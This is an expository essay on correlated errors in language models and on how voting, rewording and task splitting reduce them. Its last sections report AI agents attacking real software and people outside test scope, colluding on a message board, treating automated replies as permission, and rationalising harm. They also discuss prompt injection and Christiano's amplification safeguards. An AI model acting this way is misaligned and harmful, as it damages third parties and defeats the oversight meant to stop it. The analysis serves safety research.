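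Comparing shared errors with random choice can also overstate how similar two models are, because one wrong option may attract any model more than the others do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. On their scale, 0 means no more shared errors than this baseline predicts, and 1 is the maximum. They also compared the models' writing on separate, open-ended prompts by measuring how much two texts shrink when compressed together. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 on the error scale, and the pairs with the least similar writing averaged 0.086, which is still more shared errors than the baseline predicts.

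### Models that judge other models

Shared errors distort the results when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested judges that treat their own answer as the correct one. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it would have been wrong. The candidate's accuracy is therefore too high or too low by

$$\Pr[\text{both wrong, same answer}]-\Pr[\text{candidate right, judge wrong}]$$

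Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, and when it and a candidate are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A candidate that is right on 60% of questions, and wrong together with the judge on 15%, is overrated with a score of 64%. One that is right on 90%, and wrong together with the judge on 8%, is underrated with a score of 83%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges underrated models stronger than themselves and overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company.

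Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability a model gives to each option. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Goel and colleagues too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves ("affinity bias").

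When one acceptance is enough, asking several models also helps less if they judge similarly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none.

### Forecasts and votes that combine several models

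*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

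Some of this correlation comes from the definition of error, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people who know nothing about them choose forecasts independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of each person's error is then 0.04 from the forecast plus 0.25 from the outcome. Only the outcome part is shared, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions.

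Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of runs, while Spiro gives about 1.3. The published error figures imply that averaging the three forecasts would still have helped a little, giving a mean squared error of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model. Metaculus's human community did much better, at 0.084.

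In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The researchers conclude that majority voting "does not help" because the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

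That conclusion depends on which model the vote is compared with. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%, and it made nearly two fifths fewer errors than an average model. Someone who has labelled questions can identify the best model and use it alone, but otherwise may prefer the vote to an arbitrarily chosen model. Shared errors limited the improvement. If models of this accuracy had failed independently, the vote would have been right at least 98% of the time.

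Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Adding more models would not have fixed these errors, just as a backup system cannot help if both systems follow the same mistaken requirement.

### Why another study found an overlap of only 9.6%

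Tan and colleagues, who studied self-consistent errors by comparing 15 samples with the greedy answer, report far less overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They take this as a sign that such errors are mostly specific to one model. However, the studies measured different things.

| Study | Questions included | What has to match | Answer format | Overlap | Overlap from random choice |
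|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Both models wrong | One answer from each | Four options | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models wrong | One answer from each | Three to ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Manrique and colleagues | At least one of 15 models wrong | The wrong options chosen by the failing models | Four options | 87% | At least 33% |
| Tan and colleagues | First model consistently wrong | The second model's consistent answer | Free text | 9.6% | Near zero |

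Kim and colleagues left out every question that the second model answered correctly, whereas Tan and colleagues counted those questions as cases without overlap. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently. Because of these differences, both results can be true. As an invented example, suppose Llama is wrong on 40% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, gives the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of those, and is consistent on 40% of the matching answers. The overlap is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%, even though the two models agree on 60% of their joint errors, as on Helm.

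The answer format also matters, as it did for samples from one model. Two wrong free-text answers will hardly ever match by chance, so an overlap of 9.6% may be much further above chance than it looks. The figure also comes from a single pair of models, and the second model is five times as large as the first and probably answers more questions correctly.

The 87% figure may overstate the agreement in the Colombian study. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is not comparable with the share of pairs that match. When four models choose one wrong option and a fifth chooses another, 80% of the models chose the most popular wrong option, but only six of the ten pairs (60%) match.

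### When a second model adds information

A large vote that takes half its samples from each of two models converges on the answer with the highest average probability. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, while model B gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30%. The right answer then has an average probability of 55% and wins. If A instead gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, the right answer's average falls to 40% and the vote fails, even though a vote using only B's samples would have succeeded.

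In general, B corrects A's vote only if it prefers the right answer more strongly than A prefers the wrong one. A second model is therefore most useful where the first is unsure. On a self-consistent error, B has to be almost as certain of the right answer as A is of the wrong one. A confident but mistaken B can also overturn a right answer from A, so adding weak models to a vote can make it less accurate than the best model alone.

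Like the paired programs on the A310, two models can also reveal an error by disagreeing, even though a one-to-one vote cannot correct it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, model A gets 100 wrong and model B gets 120 wrong. Both are wrong on 50 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those.

| | Questions | A's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 860 | 30 |
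| A and B disagree | 140 | 70 |

A's answers are wrong 10% of the time overall but 3.5% of the time when B agrees. A person who checked only the 140 disagreements would find 70 of A's 100 errors. Comparing A's answers with a second sample from A would reveal none of the errors if A repeated every wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues used probes to compare several second models as detectors of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ. The table gives the AUROC scores.

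| Second model | Same family as the first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.879 |

In this test, the second model's size mattered more than its family. A much larger second model was better by more than 0.03 in either family, while one from another family was better by about 0.01 at either size.

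## Methods that change the question between attempts

A second model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first model's. A developer with one model can instead ask it a different question and derive the original answer from the response. For some mathematical functions, this method provably corrects errors that would recur if the original question were repeated.

### Random self-reduction

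Suppose a table lists a function f for every input from 0 to 999, and 5% of its entries are wrong. Looking up a wrong entry a second time gives the same wrong value. But if f is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) with all sums taken modulo 1,000, a program can draw a random r from 0 to 999 and use

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

For example, let f(x) be the last three digits of 37x, and let the table be wrong at x = 123. If r is 950, then x + r is 1,073, which becomes 73 when we keep only the last three digits. The table entries for 73 and 950 are 701 and 150. Their difference is 551, which is the correct value of f(123), since 37 × 123 = 4,551.

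For any fixed x, r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, and so is x + r. Each lookup therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a wrong entry. The two lookups are not independent, but the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their chances, which is 10%. This limit holds for every x, including those whose own entries are wrong. A majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time with three fresh values of r, and at most about 0.03% of the time with eleven.

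Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, as well as Richard Lipton, used this technique around 1990 to correct faulty programs. It spreads failures concentrated on certain inputs evenly across all inputs, so that voting can remove them. It works because each query is uniformly distributed over the inputs and the answers combine exactly. If the program drew r only from 0 to 9, and the 50 wrong entries were those from 100 to 149, then x = 110 would fail every time. JSBN had the same weakness because it chose bases from a short list of primes.

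Lipton's version also covers polynomials. To find the value of a polynomial of degree d at x, the program looks up the values at d + 1 random points on a line through x and calculates the value at x from them. A higher degree requires more lookups, so each one has to be more reliable. For degree 10, a table with 5% wrong entries gives a bound of 55% on the chance of error, which is too high for a majority vote.

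### Rewording the question

A language model could use the same identity to multiply numbers, but most questions have no such structure. The nearest substitute is to reword the question. The answers are easy to combine, because a faithful paraphrase or translation has the same answer as the original. However, the queries are no longer spread over all inputs, since every paraphrase of a question about February 1900 is still about February 1900.

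Let p(x, w) be the failure rate on question x with wording w, and let p̄(x) be its average over the wordings that the developer draws from. If each attempt uses a fresh random wording and the question has two possible answers, a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right when p̄(x) is below one half. Suppose one wording fails 80% of the time and four others fail 20% of the time. The average is 32%, so a large vote across all five wordings usually succeeds even though a vote on the first alone would usually fail. Rewording does harm if the original wording fails 30% of the time and the paraphrases fail 60% of the time.

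The benefit depends on how much the failure rate varies between wordings of the same question. Two attempts with one shared random wording both fail more often than two attempts with separate wordings, and the difference is

$$\mathbb E_{x,w}\!\left[p(x,w)^2\right]-\mathbb E_x\!\left[\bar p(x)^2\right]=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_w\,p(x,w)\right]$$

If wording does not affect any question's failure rate, the right-hand side is zero, and new wordings help no more than new samples.

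Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, argue that majority voting has a ceiling that varied prompts do not raise. Zhang and colleagues cite this result and summarise the reason as identical error correlations, which would make the difference in the formula above zero. Fadnavis and colleagues propose replacing the vote with a language model that reads the complete solutions. This model recovered some right answers even when all the solutions agreed on a wrong one, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

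*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) compared the effects of different prompt changes on ten language models, using mathematics problems and HotpotQA. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than reformatting or reordering of similar severity, by an average of about 20 percentage points. Rewording therefore produces more varied votes, but the new answer may be wrong, and a careless paraphrase may change the question's correct answer.

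Changing the framing of a short factual question may produce little variation in the answers. Graham and colleagues asked 20 such questions under three framings each, for example neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment. Leading commercial models gave very consistent answers, so a vote across the framings would have changed few of them, whether right or wrong.

The student runs behind the GPT-4.1 results in earlier sections are a larger test of different prompts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) counts a model as confidently wrong on a question for a student if at least 80% of the 50 samples agreed and at most 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 50% of the GPQA questions for at least one student, and on 28% for every student who ran the question. So more than half of these errors appeared under every prompt tried.

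That comparison probably overstates how often the errors persist when the prompt changes. On average, only 2.5 students ran each question with a given model and type of prompt, and some questions had only one student. The students may also have shared code, and a few questions seem to have wrong labels. The students also wrote only the instructions around each question, so the question itself stayed the same.

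A deliberate change to the instructions can help more than a random one. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step raised the share of correct samples by about seven percentage points on both GPQA and AIME. The majority answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong. The prompt lowered p(x) on many questions, so it helped even without a vote.

### Shuffling the answer options

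Multiple-choice questions come closer to meeting the conditions for random self-reduction. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and a program can choose an order uniformly at random and then map the model's chosen letter exactly back to the original option.

Suppose a share h of the samples choose a letter by its position, regardless of what it stands for, and the rest choose by content, picking option a with probability c_a. If every sample uses a fresh random order, each option is equally likely to appear in each position, so the position-based samples split evenly between the four options. Option a then receives a share

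$$\frac h4+(1-h)\,c_a$$

of the votes, and a large vote returns the option with the highest c_a. For example, let half the samples choose by position, with 70% of those picking C and 10% picking each other letter. Among the samples that choose by content, 40% pick the right option and 20% pick each wrong one. In an order that puts a wrong option at C, that option gets 45% of the votes and the right one only 25%. Over random orders, the right option gets 32.5% and each wrong one 22.5%, so the vote is right. If the model prefers a wrong option for its content, however, shuffling makes the vote converge on that option.

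Ding used 48 GPQA questions to test how much the order matters. Each model answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority right, shuffled orders | 29% | 39% |
| Questions with the same majority option across orders | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers that were "D" | about 16% | about 15% |

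These accuracies come from separate votes on each order. Ding does not report a vote that pools the orders, so the fall from 50% to 29% does not show that pooling would reduce accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's majority option changed with the order on 65% of the questions, so at least one vote on each of those questions was wrong. Pooling could still produce the right answer to such a question if the right option has the most support on average across the orders.

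The fall in accuracy is hard to explain. Both models chose D too rarely, but that alone should not make shuffled questions harder, because the original order already had 12 right answers under each letter. The confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap, so chance may explain part of the fall.

### Why a paraphrase can preserve a misconception

A model might answer that February 1900 had 29 days because it treats every fourth year as a leap year. It applies the same rule when the question is paraphrased, translated into French, or changed to ask whether 29 February 1900 was a real date. These changes can correct a misreading of the question, but this mistake is in the rule the model applies after reading it.

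Rewording the question for each vote leaves the false rule in place, like the misleading evidence that every juror sees. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit on majority voting for groups of solvers that share blind spots.

A better change would lead the model through different reasoning, for example by asking it to state the leap-year rule for century years and then apply that rule to 1900. Each step is a separate question with its own failure rate, and the model may answer both correctly even though it usually gets the original question wrong.

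### Voting on a million small steps

Dividing a long task into parts also lets a vote correct each mistake before it affects later work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When reasoning models were asked for the whole list of moves in earlier experiments, their success rates collapsed beyond five or six disks.

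Meyerson and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1-mini for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the following prompt. For each step, the software drew replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded and replaced replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

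To calculate the error of this stopping rule, suppose there is one wrong answer, which each vote gives with probability p, and voting stops at a lead of d. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by d, and swap the right and wrong votes. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by d. The original contained d more right votes than wrong ones, so the swap multiplies its probability by (p/(1 − p))ᵈ. Every sequence that ends wrongly is the mirror image of exactly one that ends rightly, so the chance of a wrong result is (p/(1 − p))ᵈ times the chance of a right one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

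$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer wins}]=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

The next table applies this to 1,048,575 steps with p = 0.01.

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10,486 | essentially 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 107 | essentially 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.011 | 99% |

Increasing the lead by one takes about one more vote per step and divides the error by about 99. The lead needed for a given chance of success therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three achieves this if p is below about 0.36%, and their trials suggested that GPT-4.1-mini met that requirement.

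Voting to a fixed lead is also more efficient than a vote of fixed size, because it takes extra samples only when the answers are close. At p = 0.01, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, while voting to a lead of three is wrong about once in a million and uses 3.06 votes on average. Ding found a similar saving in a simulation that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus. This rule used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, but the majority was still wrong on 60.3% of the questions.

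Voting on complete solutions would not have worked for the puzzle. At an error rate of p = 0.01 per move, an attempt at 1,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 23,000 tries, so two attempts would almost never both be correct. For the same reason, Lyons and Vanderkulk's triplicated computer became more reliable when they divided it into modules.

### Discarded replies and difficult steps

Discarding long replies had little effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones, but few replies were that long. The effect on particular steps was larger. If every step had the same failure rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the software accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones, and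 discarding those replies reduced the number.

The excess shows that some steps were much harder than others. On those steps, discarding works like a weak checker. Suppose 60% of the replies to a step are wrong, and the rule discards 80% of the wrong replies and 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 replies, 12 wrong and 36 right ones remain. This lowers the failure rate from 60% to 25%, so voting works where it would otherwise have failed.

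If a step's failure rate stays above one half, the scheme will probably choose the wrong answer, and raising the lead makes this more likely. At a failure rate of 0.6, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time with a lead of three and 84% with a lead of four. If a task has ten such steps, the chance of getting all ten right with a lead of three is about 1 in 2.6 million.

A small trial can easily miss steps that a model always gets wrong. Before the full run, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini attempt 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice each, and no step failed both times. But if ten of the 1,048,575 steps always failed, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 91% of the time. The full run had at least one unusually hard step, which took 18 rounds of voting.

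If a difficulty comes from the names used in the prompt, the software could randomly rename the pegs for each vote and then translate the move back to the original names, as with shuffled answer options. Renaming would not help if the model misunderstood the strategy.

### Who supplies the division

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step so that they could measure how reliably a model follows a plan without also testing whether it can devise one. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when the prompt contains none. The puzzle has a known solution, which let them measure the error rate in advance, and a short conventional program can solve it. The result is therefore strong evidence that voting can keep a long routine free of errors, but it does not show that a model can divide an unfamiliar task into reliable steps.

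Finding a division is itself a question for the model, with its own p(x). A vote among several proposed plans converges on the model's usual plan, which may be wrong. The same problem arises when the division is meant to provide safety, as in Paul Christiano's proposals, which the next section describes.

Votes on individual steps cannot reveal a mistake in the plan. Meyerson and colleagues' strategy for the Towers of Hanoi works for an even number of disks. A common strategy for an even number alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right, going from the third peg back to the first, and making the only legal move with another disk. With 20 disks, this carries the stack to the third peg. With 19 disks, the same rule carries it to the middle peg. All 524,287 votes could be unanimous and correctly follow the rule, and the stack would still finish on the wrong peg.

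## Repetition as a safeguard against misaligned behaviour

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. It can fail by giving a wrong answer or by doing something its developers and users do not want, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a computer outside its task. The second kind, called *misaligned behaviour*, has its own failure rate p(x), where x is everything the agent has read so far, including the record of its own earlier actions.

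### Three copies that deliberate and vote

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building powerful systems out of many weaker agents that each handle a small part of a problem. Dividing the work this way can make failures accumulate. If a task takes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result, the task fails 9.6% of the time. A larger task that needs ten such tasks to succeed fails 63% of the time.

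In 2016 Christiano suggested countering this with *reliability amplification*. He assumes that a randomly drawn agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and works against its users with probability ε. The system draws three agents and lets them talk. Each agent then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Two or three bad agents will probably get their way, but the chance of drawing that many is only 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. A single bad agent is much more common, at about 3%. If the system then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The benefit therefore depends on how well the two aligned agents recognise good proposals. If a lone bad agent wins with probability u, the group fails with probability

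$$\varepsilon'=3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2u+3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$$

In the best case, when u is zero, the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If u is 0.1, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.32%. Combining three such groups into a larger group lowers it to 0.10%, and combining three of those larger groups lowers it to 0.03%, so 27 agents reach the failure rate that three could reach with perfect recognition. If u is one third or more, voting doesn't help at all.

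Recognition is difficult because an agent, unlike a program that does arithmetic, often has many acceptable actions. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. If agents with different good answers can't agree, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A plurality vote can even make a rare failure common. Suppose the bad answer has probability 2% and each of 98 good answers has probability 1%. A vote over many thousands of draws then almost always returns the bad answer. Approval voting can avoid this, because an agent can approve a good proposal that it would not have made. The agents then check each other's proposals, and these checks have their own failure rate.

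The agents must also have similar abilities. Even when a bad agent can't win with its own proposal, its vote can decide between the other two proposals. If it is much more capable than the other agents, it can vote for a proposal with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Separate samples from one model meet this condition, but a strong model reviewed by two weaker ones does not.

Agents that take a sequence of actions also need a shared plan. Three aligned agents might propose three different first steps, each of which makes sense only as part of the proposing agent's plan. Choosing one step commits the group to that agent, and if the agent later fails, the others cannot continue its plan. Christiano's solution requires the agents to agree on a common record of the plan, so that any of them could take it over. The million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment had such a record, since every prompt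 contained the strategy and the positions of the disks.

Discussion also uses time that the agents could have spent on the task, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. Suppose a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ in capability, while a round of dividing up work multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′. Cancelling the extra failures takes log R′/log R rounds of voting for each round of division, so the whole process gains capability only if

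$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

With R′ = 10 and u = 0.1, R is about 3.3, and each round of voting must take away no more than about half of what a round of division adds. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

One early reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If each agent fails 60% of the time on some input, at least two of three fail 65% of the time, so voting raises the failure rate. Christiano's definition excludes this case because ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent whatever the input, so p(x) is at most ε for every x, just as BPP limits the error on every input. The reader also asked where such failures would come from. If something an agent reads can turn it against its users, some inputs should do so almost every time, and if nothing it reads can, it is unclear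 why it should ever fail. An unlucky draw early in a language model's reasoning could produce an occasional bad plan, but no theorem guarantees that the chance of this is small on every input.

### Splitting a question that contains an attack

Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, *security amplification*. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it serves. If an argument reliably persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade ten copies too, so a vote among them will not prevent the sabotage.

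His remedy is to split each question among many agents so that none of them reads all of it. Suppose the simplest attack on one agent has complexity k_A. If the group can split every question into pieces with complexity below k_A, none of the pieces can contain an attack, even if the original question did. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than k_A. Groups made of groups should be even harder to attack.

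Complexity here depends on how likely a question is to come up by chance. Imagine a well-meaning person who invents questions at random by many different methods, and let μ(Q) be the probability of producing question Q. The complexity of Q is −log₂ μ(Q), in bits. Half the time, the person invents a larger question, splits it into N parts and picks one part at random. The probability of a part Q′ is therefore at least

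$$\mu(Q')\ge\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i)$$

where the sum covers all the larger questions that have Q′ as a part. Q′ is simpler than the original question if the original contributes less than 1/(2N) of this sum. With 16 parts, each part must leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. "When did this happen?" can meet this condition, because it could belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. A part that repeats a long, unusual argument word for word cannot.

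Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity, and the remedy also assumes, among other things, that agents can split any question above some basic level. He notes that this fails for some skills. A translator who never sees the whole sentence translates it worse, and after enough splitting the group may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. Such a limited group might still solve hard problems by combining enough simple steps, but this is an open question.

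The pieces at the basic level must also be safe. Christiano suggests looking for attacks by testing random questions, and considers 100 million tests feasible. If none is an attack, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 100 million random questions are attacks, and no single attack has a complexity below about 25 bits. If no piece is more than 2ᵏ times as likely to be given to a group as to appear in the random test, the failure rate in use is at most 2ᵏ times the rate on random questions. For k = 10, that limit is about 3 in 100,000, and at k = 25 it reaches 100%.

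Finally, the safeguard requires a group of cooperative agents to be cooperative as a whole. One agent could answer the question "What does the user want?" and another could work out which behaviour best achieves it. Answering either question is harmless, but a system that acts on the second answer is pursuing its own estimate of the user's wishes and may resist when the user tries to correct it. Voting on each answer separately would not reveal this, just as a system can make every move in the Towers of Hanoi without error and still move the stack to the wrong peg.

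### Inputs that an adversary chooses

If one request in a million contains wording that makes an agent leak a file, ordinary users will almost never see the failure, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it in every request. The agent's failure rate is then p(x), the probability of failure on that input x, regardless of the average over ordinary requests. The same was true of primality tests when attackers supplied the composite numbers.

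Voting still gives some protection against weak attacks. If a wording works 1% of the time and an attacker tries it 100 times, letting three copies vote on each request lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 2.9%. But voting raises the success rate of a wording that already works more than half the time, so the attacker only has to find one like that.

Developers therefore need to measure resistance to attacks separately from ordinary behaviour. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, resists prompt injections much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

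An average can also mislead when there is no attacker. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra did worse than Sol in a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

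Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better on most tasks but worse in one rare situation, which has little weight in an average over ordinary tasks. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

### Actions that a vote cannot undo

When a model only writes answers, the software can collect ten of them and discard nine. But if ten agents each act on the world before anyone compares their actions, voting afterwards cannot undo a sent message or a deleted file. Running more agents then raises the chance of harm, because a single failure is enough to cause it. Hägele and colleagues also consider it impractical to combine whole runs of an agent in the real world, where the starting state usually cannot be restored.

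The vote must therefore come before the action. Suppose an irreversible action goes ahead only if three copies all approve it. If each copy wrongly approves a harmful action 10% of the time, all three do so 0.1% of the time. But if each copy wrongly rejects 5% of harmless actions, the rule blocks 14% of them. And if the proposal includes an argument that persuades each copy 95% of the time, all three approve the harmful action 86% of the time. Copies that review each step separately can also miss a harmful plan whose steps look innocent.

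A check before acting is useful only if it can stop the action. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### Agents that joined an attack together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

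The 700 are 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 are a few per cent of the total. None of these percentages estimates p(x) for a fixed input, because the agents had different tasks and read different messages.

The agents were not separate draws either, because they had read each other's messages, which became part of their inputs. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a breakthrough. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, so each might have joined even in isolation after reading the same messages, or the growing participation of the others might have drawn it in. Investigators would have to give the same messages to many isolated copies to separate these explanations,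 but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model. METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The incident also shows that agents in Christiano's scheme could persuade each other to do harm if they talk before they vote. On the message board, agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One tried to postpone its experiment but appears to have gone ahead under pressure from another agent. Keeping the copies apart until they vote would prevent this, but it would also prevent the discussion that lets aligned copies agree on a good proposal.

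Repeated checking has a similar weakness. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Extra analyses by the same model would tend to repeat such a bias.

### Ten runs out of 122

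AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident from July. AISI gave agents internet access and a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

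The overall rate of 8.2% combines seven models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is an average over different inputs. AISI used two simulated networks, and some prompts contained mistakes that made the agent think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

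The figure could therefore mean that every run had a 21% chance of misconduct, or that misconduct was certain under the conditions of nine runs and impossible under those of the rest. If 11 isolated copies voted on whether to take the action, the failure rate would drop to about 1.5% in the first case and stay at 21% in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires running each scenario several times, with nothing carried over between runs.

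Anthropic later ran part of this experiment. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company restarted models from one point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack was a repeatable error at that point, and a majority vote among three copies of Mythos 5 would have chosen it about 92% of the time.

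The rate of 83% applies only from that point, which was part of a run already known to have gone wrong. If a quarter of all runs reached a similar point and 83% of those then attacked, the overall rate would be 21%, as in the table. Misconduct can therefore look occasional when measured from the start of a task but consistent when measured from a later step. A vote on the earlier steps might keep the agent from reaching the critical point, but a vote at that point would usually favour the attack.

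AISI also changed the input, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. Errors that always go in the same direction suggest a bias, which more samples would not remove.

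When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would cause harm, it often agreed that it would and then attacked anyway, so its answers were better than its choice of action. Software that asked several fresh copies whether an action was harmful, and blocked it if they said yes, might have stopped attacks that copies voting on the next action would have approved. The low attack rates of the other three models suggest that a different model could also serve as the reviewer.

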